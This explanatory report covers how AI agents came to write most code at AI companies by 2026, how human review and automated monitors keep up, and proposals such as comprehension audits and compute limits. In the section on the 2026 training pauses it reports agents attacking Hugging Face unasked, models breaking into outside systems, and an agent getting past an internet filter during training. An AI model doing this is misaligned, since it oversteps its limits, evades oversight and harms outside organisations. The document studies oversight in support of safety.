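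According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run code. The 80% figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company considers it conservative, partly because other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. Its leaders' earlier public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code.

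Other companies give similar figures. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Google says AI generates 75% of its new code and engineers approve it, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman says AI writes 80% of his company's code.

Review gets harder as the total amount of code grows, but a high AI-written share needn't make it harder, because a thousand lines take about as long to read whoever wrote them. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality, but review time depends on quantity. If engineers used to spend an hour and a half a day checking one another's code, they would now need twelve hours to check it equally carefully.

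Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. Later in the same document, it reports that review "has become a new bottleneck" already. It explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If review takes a share $r$ of the time needed for a change, and AI makes everything else $s$ times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

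$$\frac{1}{r + \frac{1-r}{s}}.$$

Suppose review used to take 20% of the time. Making the rest eight times as fast would speed up the whole process by a factor of 3.3, and even instant coding would raise that only to 5. To go faster, the company would have to shorten each review, automate some of the work, or skip review.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates research tasks from 0, where AI has no part in the work, to 5, where no person is involved. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads". Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's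 role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages.

In work that Claude leads, a person makes a high-level request, supervises, corrects the course when necessary, and approves the result. A person therefore approves all of this work, at least by definition, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. An engineer who asks for a faster data loader, sees that the new one is faster, and accepts it without reading the code has met the definition.

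Anthropic seems to be moving further from line-by-line reading. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described a series of steps by which organisations adopt AI and placed Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 3, automatic reviews and limits on agents' inputs provide the protection, and people intervene only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once.

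Machines also do most of the checking of the agents' work. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any given time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system, which looks at records of the work afterwards, flagged about 100,000 records a week for more automated review. According to Raj, about 50 a week reached a person.

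People can study fifty cases a week properly instead of approving hundreds without thinking. But they see only one in 2,000 of the flagged records, and software chooses which. The monitors also look for dangerous actions, so they might not block an agent that misunderstood an experiment and wrote up a wrong conclusion.

### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) measures how often people have to help coding agents. An automatic classifier grouped the tasks researchers gave these agents by how long each would take a person. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. Success rates generally rose from January, although the analysis excludes tasks with unclear outcomes.

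People at OpenAI were therefore still correcting much of the longer work. OpenAI says people also set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up very little of what its agents write. But the agents were producing far more than anyone could follow closely. In mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, so a researcher watching an average share of this work as it happened would have to follow almost 25 hours of it every day. As recently as May, the agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

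An intervention also doesn't show that anyone read the code. A researcher might notice that a program crashed, tell the agent to fix it, and check again only once it ran. Bodkin and colleagues call the intervention rate the closest thing to a measure of understanding in either company's figures, but note that it doesn't distinguish this kind of correction from one based on knowing how the code works.

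Anthropic reports that its staff corrected, redirected or took over from Claude less and less often over the year to May 2026. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. A session counted as successful if another copy of Claude judged that the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. Both trends could reflect better work or less careful supervision, because a mistake that nobody notices leads to no correction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on millions of interactions with its models, found that Claude Code was working on its own for longer outside the company, which leaves people fewer natural moments to look at the work.

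Some OpenAI researchers say they or their colleagues now read little of what models produce. Daniel Selsam wrote in 2026 that researchers there were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research done by models, and that he barely looked at raw code himself. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff had no real choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another had produced. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are the impressions of two people at a company with many researchers, but they describe a change that would not show up in either company's published figures.

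### How much faster the research is going

The companies reported all of these figures themselves and chose what to count. The problem is most obvious in their estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers an outside guess, with low confidence, that the effect was like staff working about 1.55 times as fast.

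The size of the speed-up affects how much code people must read for each advance. If output had risen fourfold and code eightfold, each unit of useful work would come with twice as much code as before. With a 1.55-fold rise in output, it would come with about five times as much. The comparison is rough because the figures for code and output cover different groups of staff.

Safety decisions have sometimes relied on similarly thin evidence. Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk from automated research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the model did too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

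METR later got much better access. From mid-August to late October 2026, it analysed internal data from Anthropic and interviewed staff. On 5 November, it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that much of the acceleration came from AI's help with the research.

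Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research due to AI. That finding is compatible with METR's estimate, which covers acceleration from every cause, because AI might account for only part of it. METR also warned that the doubling might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and its own team disagreed about some of the analysis. Anthropic removed details from the published version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. He also relayed METR's view that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

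If METR is right, the people responsible for these models have about half as much time as they had a year ago to study each increase in ability before the next one.

### Review in open-source AI projects

Outsiders can measure review directly in open-source projects, where the changes and the discussion of them are public. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into use, with October 2025 to June 2026. They analysed pull requests, which are proposed changes that project members can discuss before merging.

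They looked for signs of AI in each change, such as a line that a coding tool adds automatically. In the second quarter of 2026 they found such signs in 17% of pull requests, up from 3% two quarters earlier. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no trace. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted was 2.8 times what it had been in early 2024.

They also separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, which they called fleet operators. Some of these may not have used AI. The table compares March 2024 with June 2026. It counts only reviews and comments by people other than the change's author, and only comments attached to particular lines in changes that someone reviewed.

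| Type of change | Reviewed, March 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, March 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 78.0% | 78.8% | 3.90 | 1.82 |
| AI detected | none found | 71.2% | none found | 1.44 |
| Fleet operators | 48.2% | 19.8% | 1.35 | 0.80 |

The chance that another person would review an ordinary contributor's change hardly moved. Changes with signs of AI got somewhat fewer reviews, but the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. Fleet operators are the exception. By June 2026, about four in five of their changes were merged without a formal review by anyone else, and their share of all merged changes had more than tripled since early 2024. Across all three groups, the share of changes merged without another person's review rose from 23% to 32% between the two months in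 the table, and fleet operators account for nearly all of the increase. Reviews of fleet operators' changes fell much less in projects that were active throughout the study.

Comments per line fell by more than half, but this probably overstates the decline in attention because changes also got longer. A reviewed change with no sign of AI averaged about 370 lines in March 2024 and 600 in June 2026. The figures imply that comments per change fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with signs of AI averaged about 770 lines and also received about 1.1 comments each. Leaving out fleet operators, people wrote nearly twice as many comments in June 2026 as in March 2024, on more than four times as much reviewed code. The later month covers more projects, so this comparison doesn't measure how hard any one reviewer worked. It does suggest that people mostly kept reviewing while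 the code grew faster than their comments.

Comments are also an imperfect sign of reading, since someone can study a change for an hour, find nothing wrong, and write nothing. The line counts include software-generated files, which people rarely need to discuss, and automated reviewers may now catch small mistakes before a person looks. Still, an earlier study of three large software projects, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, found that participation in review helped predict how many defects appeared after release. A large fall in comments is therefore worth investigating, even though it can't show what reviewers understood.

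### Tests in place of reading

In some projects, AI wrote code faster than anyone could have read it. AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days with one engineer supervising. A port rebuilds an existing program in a new form, such as another programming language. This one came to 535,496 lines, or about 48,700 a day. At ten lines a minute for eight hours a day, the engineer would have needed 112 working days to read it once, so tests had to replace reading.

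A port is unusually well suited to testing because the old program already shows what the new one should do. A test can run both on the same input and compare the results. The tests check the whole program's behaviour, which a person reading one file at a time might misjudge. But they cover only the situations someone thought to test, and passing them does not help the engineer explain how the new code works. Most AI research also lacks an older version that gives the right answers.

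In research, a score that people define in advance can substitute for such tests. Anthropic describes an April 2026 experiment on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the strong model's performance under this supervision, on a scale where 0% is the weak model's own performance and 100% is what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, reached 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

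People could see from the score that the agents had done well, without having to follow every experiment. The score didn't show whether the method would be useful elsewhere, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Reviewers of this kind of work may need to spend more time checking the score than the code.

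### What automated review finds

AI also reviews code. Before a change joins Anthropic's codebase, an automated reviewer based on Claude checks it for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users. The practice is spreading quickly. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from the code-hosting company GitHub showing that its Copilot tool has carried out more than 60 million reviews and that more than one in five reviews on the site now involve an AI agent.

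Anthropic's result is good evidence for adding an automated reviewer, because the company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, but it isn't evidence for removing human reviewers. Suppose that engineers catch 80 of every 100 bugs, and the automated reviewer catches a third of the rest. About 13 bugs then get through. If the engineers stop reviewing, the outcome depends on how many of their 80 the automated reviewer would also have caught. If it catches four in five of those, about 29 bugs get through. Anthropic reports only the automated reviewer's catch rate on bugs that engineers missed.

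According to Anthropic, its engineers wrote the code in that analysis. Claude now writes most of the company's code, and a model may miss the same mistakes when reviewing code as when writing it. A more encouraging example is from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error to a thousandth of its former rate. People could confirm this by counting errors, without relying on Claude's assessment of its own work.

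Human judgement still helps in choosing what to try. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the person's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November. But at 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A supervisor who accepted every suggestion would have avoided some unhelpful paths but also replaced many good decisions.

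### What people learn when AI does the work

Reviewers need to read code and find faults in it, and using AI may weaken both skills. In Shen and Tamkin's experiments, developers who learned a programming library with AI's help understood its concepts less well and did worse at reading code and debugging than those who learned without it. The participants were new to the library. Someone who had worked with a system for years before using AI might lose less, but a company's new staff are closer to the people in the experiments.

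Bodkin and colleagues also cite a study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who relied on a language model to write essays remembered less of what they had written and felt less ownership of it. Essay writing is very different from AI research, but one Anthropic employee describes something similar, saying that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

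Colleagues may also be explaining less to one another. Some teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main channels for technical questions also declined, apparently because researchers were asking coding agents instead. This saves time, but when an agent answers the question, no colleague learns what the researcher is building or where it goes wrong.

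### Whether volume or strangeness came first

Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of AI output is likely to overwhelm human oversight well before AI produces work that experts can't understand. The evidence so far mostly supports this. Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff thought that by mid-2026 Claude's code was about as good as human code. The company's standard for good code includes being clear enough for another engineer to understand and extend. In the open-source projects, reviewers made about as many comments on changes that showed signs of AI use as on other changes. The OpenAI researchers who stopped reading the code complained about depending on the models, not about trying and failing to follow the code.

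This evidence has a gap, because people can't find out that code is too strange to understand unless they try to read it. Strangeness may already be a problem in other parts of AI research. Nobody can read a model's weights, and Chen and colleagues write in their survey of self-improving systems that automated researchers produce fluent papers "whose claims resist auditing". A wrong conclusion in a well-written paper can be harder to notice than a crash in a program.

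The two objections are also connected. To understand a change, a reviewer has to know the parts of the system it affects. Suppose a typical change involves five parts, and the reviewer is equally likely to know each one. If the reviewer knows 90% of the system, the chance of knowing all five parts is $0.9^5$, or 59%. If the reviewer has fallen behind and knows only half, the chance is 3%. Even ordinary code then becomes hard to understand because so much of the code around it is unfamiliar. A company that later slowed its agents down would have to give its reviewers time to relearn the system before they could judge the next change.

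## 2026: plans to keep AI research within human understanding

Several plans published in 2026 would stop or slow AI research so that people can understand it. Under comprehension audits, work would stop if the people responsible for it couldn't explain it. Other plans would limit the computing power that companies use for research or the AI models that do the research. These limits would give people more time to understand the work, but nobody would check whether they did.

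### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits to test people instead of code. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, pick a "contribution", a piece of research or engineering that somebody is accountable for. Examples are a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes and agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

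The process has six stages:

1. **Onboarding.** The auditors, who need the technical skill of subject experts, learn the company's systems and methods much as new staff would.
2. **Monitoring.** They follow code changes, experiments, the use of computing and upcoming releases, and look for signs of falling attention, such as fewer review comments.
3. **Selection.** They choose contributions within a fixed budget, some at random and some because of warning signs.
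4. **Audit.** They study the contribution, question the people responsible and grade their understanding.
5. **Response.** The company fixes any gaps or appeals to a review board.
6. **Strategic updates.** The auditors report trends and revise the grading standards.

The meeting might last up to 90 minutes and resembles the oral examination of a thesis. The contributors may use an AI assistant to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the software's behaviour and the process they followed, and a good familiarity with the findings and analysis. They don't have to explain a trained model's behaviour beyond what the field already knows.

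That last exemption is unavoidable, because nobody could pass without it. But it also allows a team to pass by explaining exactly how it trained a model whose goals nobody can read.

| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team can explain everything important that the auditors examined | None, apart from optional advice |
| Conditional pass | The team can't explain a less critical part, perhaps because an expert left | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
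| Failure | The team has a critical gap, or gives weak answers throughout an important area | The company pauses the work and every release that depends on it |
| Unable to assess | The meeting doesn't take place in time | The same restrictions apply until it does |

A "release" includes use inside the company, where the most capable models often run before the public gets them. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases, and these restrictions stay in force during an appeal. The company's own engineering and research leaders enforce the rules, and the auditors check that they do. The gate therefore relies on staff following the rules, with no technical barrier behind it.

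Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases. In the first, a team has built a program that runs many training experiments and automatically sends the best-scoring model to a queue used by other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and somebody reviewed every change. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the program leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking. A colleague then finds in the code that the program gives an unfinished run the median of the other runs' scores, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails, and the program can't send any more models to the queue until the team finds out whether it has.

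In the second case, an engineer sees a test score swing by six points, repeats the test, and reports the second result without finding the cause. The engineer's argument for ignoring the first result is wrong, but the team passes because the engineer knows what happened, what the possible causes were, and why the team didn't investigate further. A pass therefore shows that people understand their work, which may still contain mistakes.

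### How many audits are enough

Suppose a share $f$ of a company's contributions would fail an audit. If the auditors choose $n$ of them at random and the results are independent, all $n$ pass with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

$$D = 1-(1-f)^n,$$

and the number of audits needed for a given chance $D$ is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-D)}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

For a failure rate of 25% and a 99% chance of detection, the right-hand side is 16.01, so the auditors need 17 audits. For a failure rate of 5% it is 89.8, so they need 90. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures:

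| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of detection | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A company that runs 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly notice if its staff could no longer explain 25% of their work. But if only 5% of contributions would fail an audit, the company would have a 58% chance of finding a failure that quarter. If only 1% would fail, the chance would be 16%.

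Finding one failure also leaves most of the others in place. If a company completes 400 contributions in a quarter and 100 of them would fail, 17 random audits will catch about four, and the other 96 or so will go ahead. The audits are mainly meant to reveal widespread problems and will probably miss a single bad contribution. Bodkin and colleagues want a failure to trigger closer scrutiny, and they rely on warning signs to find rarer problems. In their first fictional case, the warning signs were that the team's output had tripled while review comments per line fell.

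The arithmetic also assumes that auditors choose contributions from across the company. Suppose they save time by visiting four of its 20 teams and auditing four contributions from each. If five of the teams understand none of their work, the auditors have a 28% chance of missing all five. Auditing 16 contributions chosen independently from across the company would miss the problem only about 1% of the time.

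### Cramming, access and cost

Staff who learn that an audit is coming might study code they had never read, so the auditors prepare without telling the team and then give too little notice of the meeting for anyone to fill a serious gap in their knowledge. Contributors must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, and the auditors compare their answers with records made during it. Follow-up questions also help, as they did in the case of the unfinished runs, where the first answers had sounded fine.

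Cramming for an audit would be hard with something like the port of Bun, which has half a million lines, but much easier with a small experiment. If half the teams that ought to fail could pass by cramming, a true failure rate of 25% would look like 12.5%. The chance of finding at least one failure in 17 audits would fall from 99% to 90%, and the auditors would need 35 audits to bring it back to 99%.

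Giving auditors access is probably the harder problem. They need source code, training materials, plans and computing records, and weeks or months to understand them. Without the code, they can't tell whether an explanation is correct or just a confident guess. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. In December, Zvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were doing good things by letting evaluators in but had not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

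Bodkin and colleagues propose a fairly small trial in which two full-time auditors would do 22 audits over three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting onboarding and setting up access. At the same rate, 90 audits a quarter would need about eight auditors and a little over 600 hours from company staff. Finding eight auditors may be difficult, since they must understand frontier research but not work for the company they audit.

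Halting a release could cost a company far more than the audits, so the company would have a strong reason to press for lenient grades. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations can do the audits and that most of these depend on companies' voluntary cooperation. They think the best protection would be compulsory audits by accredited auditors whom the company doesn't choose.

Nobody has tested the grading on real research teams. In the proposed trial, auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90% of the time. But if they found almost no gaps in understanding, the company wouldn't know whether its staff understood their work or the questions were too easy. The trial also wouldn't include the power to stop anything.

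### Limits on computing and on the models that do research

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by Eli Lifland and three colleagues, set out four ways for the US government to slow AI research. None of these methods depends on how well researchers understand their work.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, during which the government would require companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for outside customers. The companies would keep earning money but couldn't train better models. The second, looser option would reserve, for example, 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable.

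Companies could try to disguise ordinary research as safety research. The AI Futures Project team would therefore make them publish the results of all work in the safety share, and nearly all of its code. A company that used the share to improve its models would then pay for work that benefits its rivals. But companies might leave their best methods out of safety research to keep them secret. The team would start with a safety share of about 5% and adjust the rules before raising it.

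Under the third option, companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. People would then have that time to study the model before it helped build its successors, and the public would probably get to use it before the company's researchers did.

A simple model shows how such a lag would work. Suppose AI does all the research and progress at any time is proportional to the ability $C$ of the models that do it. With a lag of $\tau$ months,

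$$\frac{dC}{dt} = k\,C(t-\tau).$$

Steady growth at a rate $r$ then requires $r = k e^{-r\tau}$. If ability would double every six months without a lag, a nine-month lag stretches the doubling time to about 10.7 months, which makes growth about 1.8 times slower. If ability would double every month, the same lag stretches the doubling time to about 4.3 months, which makes growth more than four times slower. This fits the team's forecast that a lag would have its largest effect in a fast takeoff. The team adds that people who doubt a fast takeoff should mind the rule less, because such people expect it to change little.

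A lag does less to limit the amount of code that people have to review. In December 2026, the rule would have allowed models that finished training by March. Anthropic's engineers were already merging eight times as much code in the spring of 2026 as in 2024, so such models can probably write code faster than reviewers can check it.

All these rules need auditors with extensive access inside the companies. To enforce the computing shares, auditors would have to check that work labeled as customer work really was for customers. A company might otherwise pay another firm to produce training data and buy back the results, so the team would forbid purchases of AI-generated data. To enforce the lag, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

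Under the fourth option, several outside assessors would estimate how likely each company's work was to cause an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would set a monthly limit on that risk, about 1% per company in the team's example. The team derived this limit from an illustrative estimate that, with such a rule, the US could hold the total risk to about 40% while staying ahead of China. Three companies at the limit would together reach 40% in about 17 months. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a catastrophic failure once in a billion flight-hours. The team considers 1% enormously high, but thinks even this limit might be extremely difficult to meet while AI changes so quickly.

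A company could stay under the limit by making a good safety case, so it would gain from using a slower method that people could monitor more easily. The team considers this the best option in principle. But it depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would try to influence that judgement, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of computing is cruder but harder to abuse.

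OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that safety cases should come before further frontier training runs. The Venice meeting had suggested a similar step two years earlier for models that passed a warning threshold. OpenAI's proposal would not, by itself, require anyone to understand the code that agents write between runs.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the promise of outside evaluators

The AI Futures Project team was responding to "Pacing the Frontier", a short public letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The Next Web reported that 1,134 people signed it on the first day, asking Washington for a way to slow AI. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

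The signatories ask the US government to support international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. Zvi strongly endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that the signatories want the means to slow down later and aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The letter doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would carry out any review. It shows that many people who build these systems think nobody currently has a workable way to slow development.

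US officials had already held back some finished models. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Such measures restrict who can use a finished model, but they don't stop a company from using it internally to build the next one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for a slowdown. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety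 work could greatly reduce the danger, but he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

His plan has three steps. First, each company embeds a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, and gives them lasting access similar to that of employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Bodkin and colleagues list "capability checkpoints" among the plan's conditions, which would tie a slowdown to what models can do rather than to what people understand.

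The evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, says they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". The evaluators' duties are to check and report, so a company could keep working while they objected. Comprehension audits could use the same access, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to let evaluators test what its staff understand.

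*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators by then. Zvi replied that a reluctant company could easily game the assessments and that the law would need "teeth".

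### How the plans compare with the counter of 2001

The table compares these plans with Yudkowsky's improvements counter.

| Plan | What triggers a check or limit | Who checks | What happens if nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements counter | 50,000 unvalidated improvements | The programmers | Self-improvement stops |
| Comprehension audit | Auditors select a contribution | Outside auditors | Selected work stops, and the rest continues |
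| Shares of computing | The rule applies continuously | Outside auditors | Research continues on a small share |
| Nine-month lag | A model finishes training | Outside auditors | The model becomes available after nine months |
| Embedded evaluators | They have continuous access | Outside evaluators | Work continues |

Only the counter stops everything when nobody responds. Comprehension audits stop the contributions that auditors have selected, because a missed meeting counts as a failure. The lag, by contrast, lets a company use the model after nine months even if nobody has studied it.

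The later plans improve on the counter in other ways. An auditor asks people to explain the changes, whereas a programmer could reset the counter without reading any of them. The reviewers also come from outside, so they have less to gain from letting the work continue. The plans restrict companies rather than relying on an AI to leave a piece of code alone. Companies can still evade rules, so all the later plans need people inside the companies to check.

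### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training in 2026 after their AI systems took unauthorised actions. Fortune (2026) linked the pauses to such actions during cybersecurity tests and to growing concern among employees.

The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and restarted it on 28 August.

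Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them months earlier. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. But Fortune reported in September that both companies were said to be working on new, more powerful models.

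OpenAI paused work again that month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet connection and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

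These pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice, at least for a few weeks. But they began only after something had gone wrong, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the counter to stop a program before anyone had noticed a problem. In July, OpenAI did not discover who was behind the attack until a week after it had ended. Each company also decided for itself what to stop and under what conditions to restart.

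### The case against waiting

Some researchers want to automate AI research from start to finish without human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues describe this as the aim of a research agenda that Lu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. The start-up Recursive also embraces recursive self-improvement and uses automated review to catch systems that cheat on their tests. Andrej Karpathy's open-source project autoresearch already runs experiments in a loop without anyone reviewing the intermediate work.

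The case for this is that if AI does the research much faster than people can follow it, every human check delays the benefits, which Amodei himself expects to include cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Automated reviewers can also examine every change, while the auditors in the examples above would see a few dozen contributions a quarter. Human reviewers miss bugs, and some have already stopped reading the code.

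Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and that both Lu and colleagues and Recursive acknowledge that safety is still an open research problem. They would require human oversight until somebody makes a strong safety case for removing it. This seems reasonable for changes that could affect a model's goals, where people have no reliable score to check. It is less persuasive for routine speed-ups that anyone can measure.

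Other critics accept a role for people but doubt the case for slowing down. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. Their summary in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* says it is less clear how much this will accelerate AI's abilities or create severe risks. The institute's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* calls the term "pacing" vague and warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth and other benefits. Even so, it supports some preparation, partly because an unprepared government might respond to a public backlash with a bad policy, such as a broad ban on new data centres.

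Competition is a more practical objection. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that a slowdown may be necessary, along with a belief that no company can risk slowing down alone. An agreement between companies would solve that problem, but Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause.

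Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece published before Amodei's September essay, argues that his safety proposals would protect established companies from new competitors. Amodei has replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down the leading companies, Fortune (2026) reported in August. A limit on leading companies' computing would fit that description better than a costly mandatory audit for every small developer. Bodkin and colleagues would audit the leading companies first. Critics whose responses were collected by The AI Daily Brief asked why employees wanted Washington to stop work that their own companies could stop.

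Competition between countries is harder to deal with. The AI Futures Project team estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. On that estimate, the US could slow down alone for at most about a year. The team thinks slowing down alone would still be worthwhile, especially if companies used the time to protect their models from theft.

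Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new abilities from the public. Delaying only the public release would give reviewers inside the companies no extra time.

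Governments took some smaller steps. Amodei's November essay mentions a hotline between the US and China for reporting AI incidents. It also says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with Trump in September, recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

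A compulsory limit would probably need a new law. The AI Futures Project team wrote that the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down. A commenter on their post objected that no existing statute explicitly mentions shares of computing, frontier training runs or caps on ability, and that Congress would take too long to pass one. Amodei also said that laws take a long time to pass, and wanted companies to agree on voluntary standards in the meantime.
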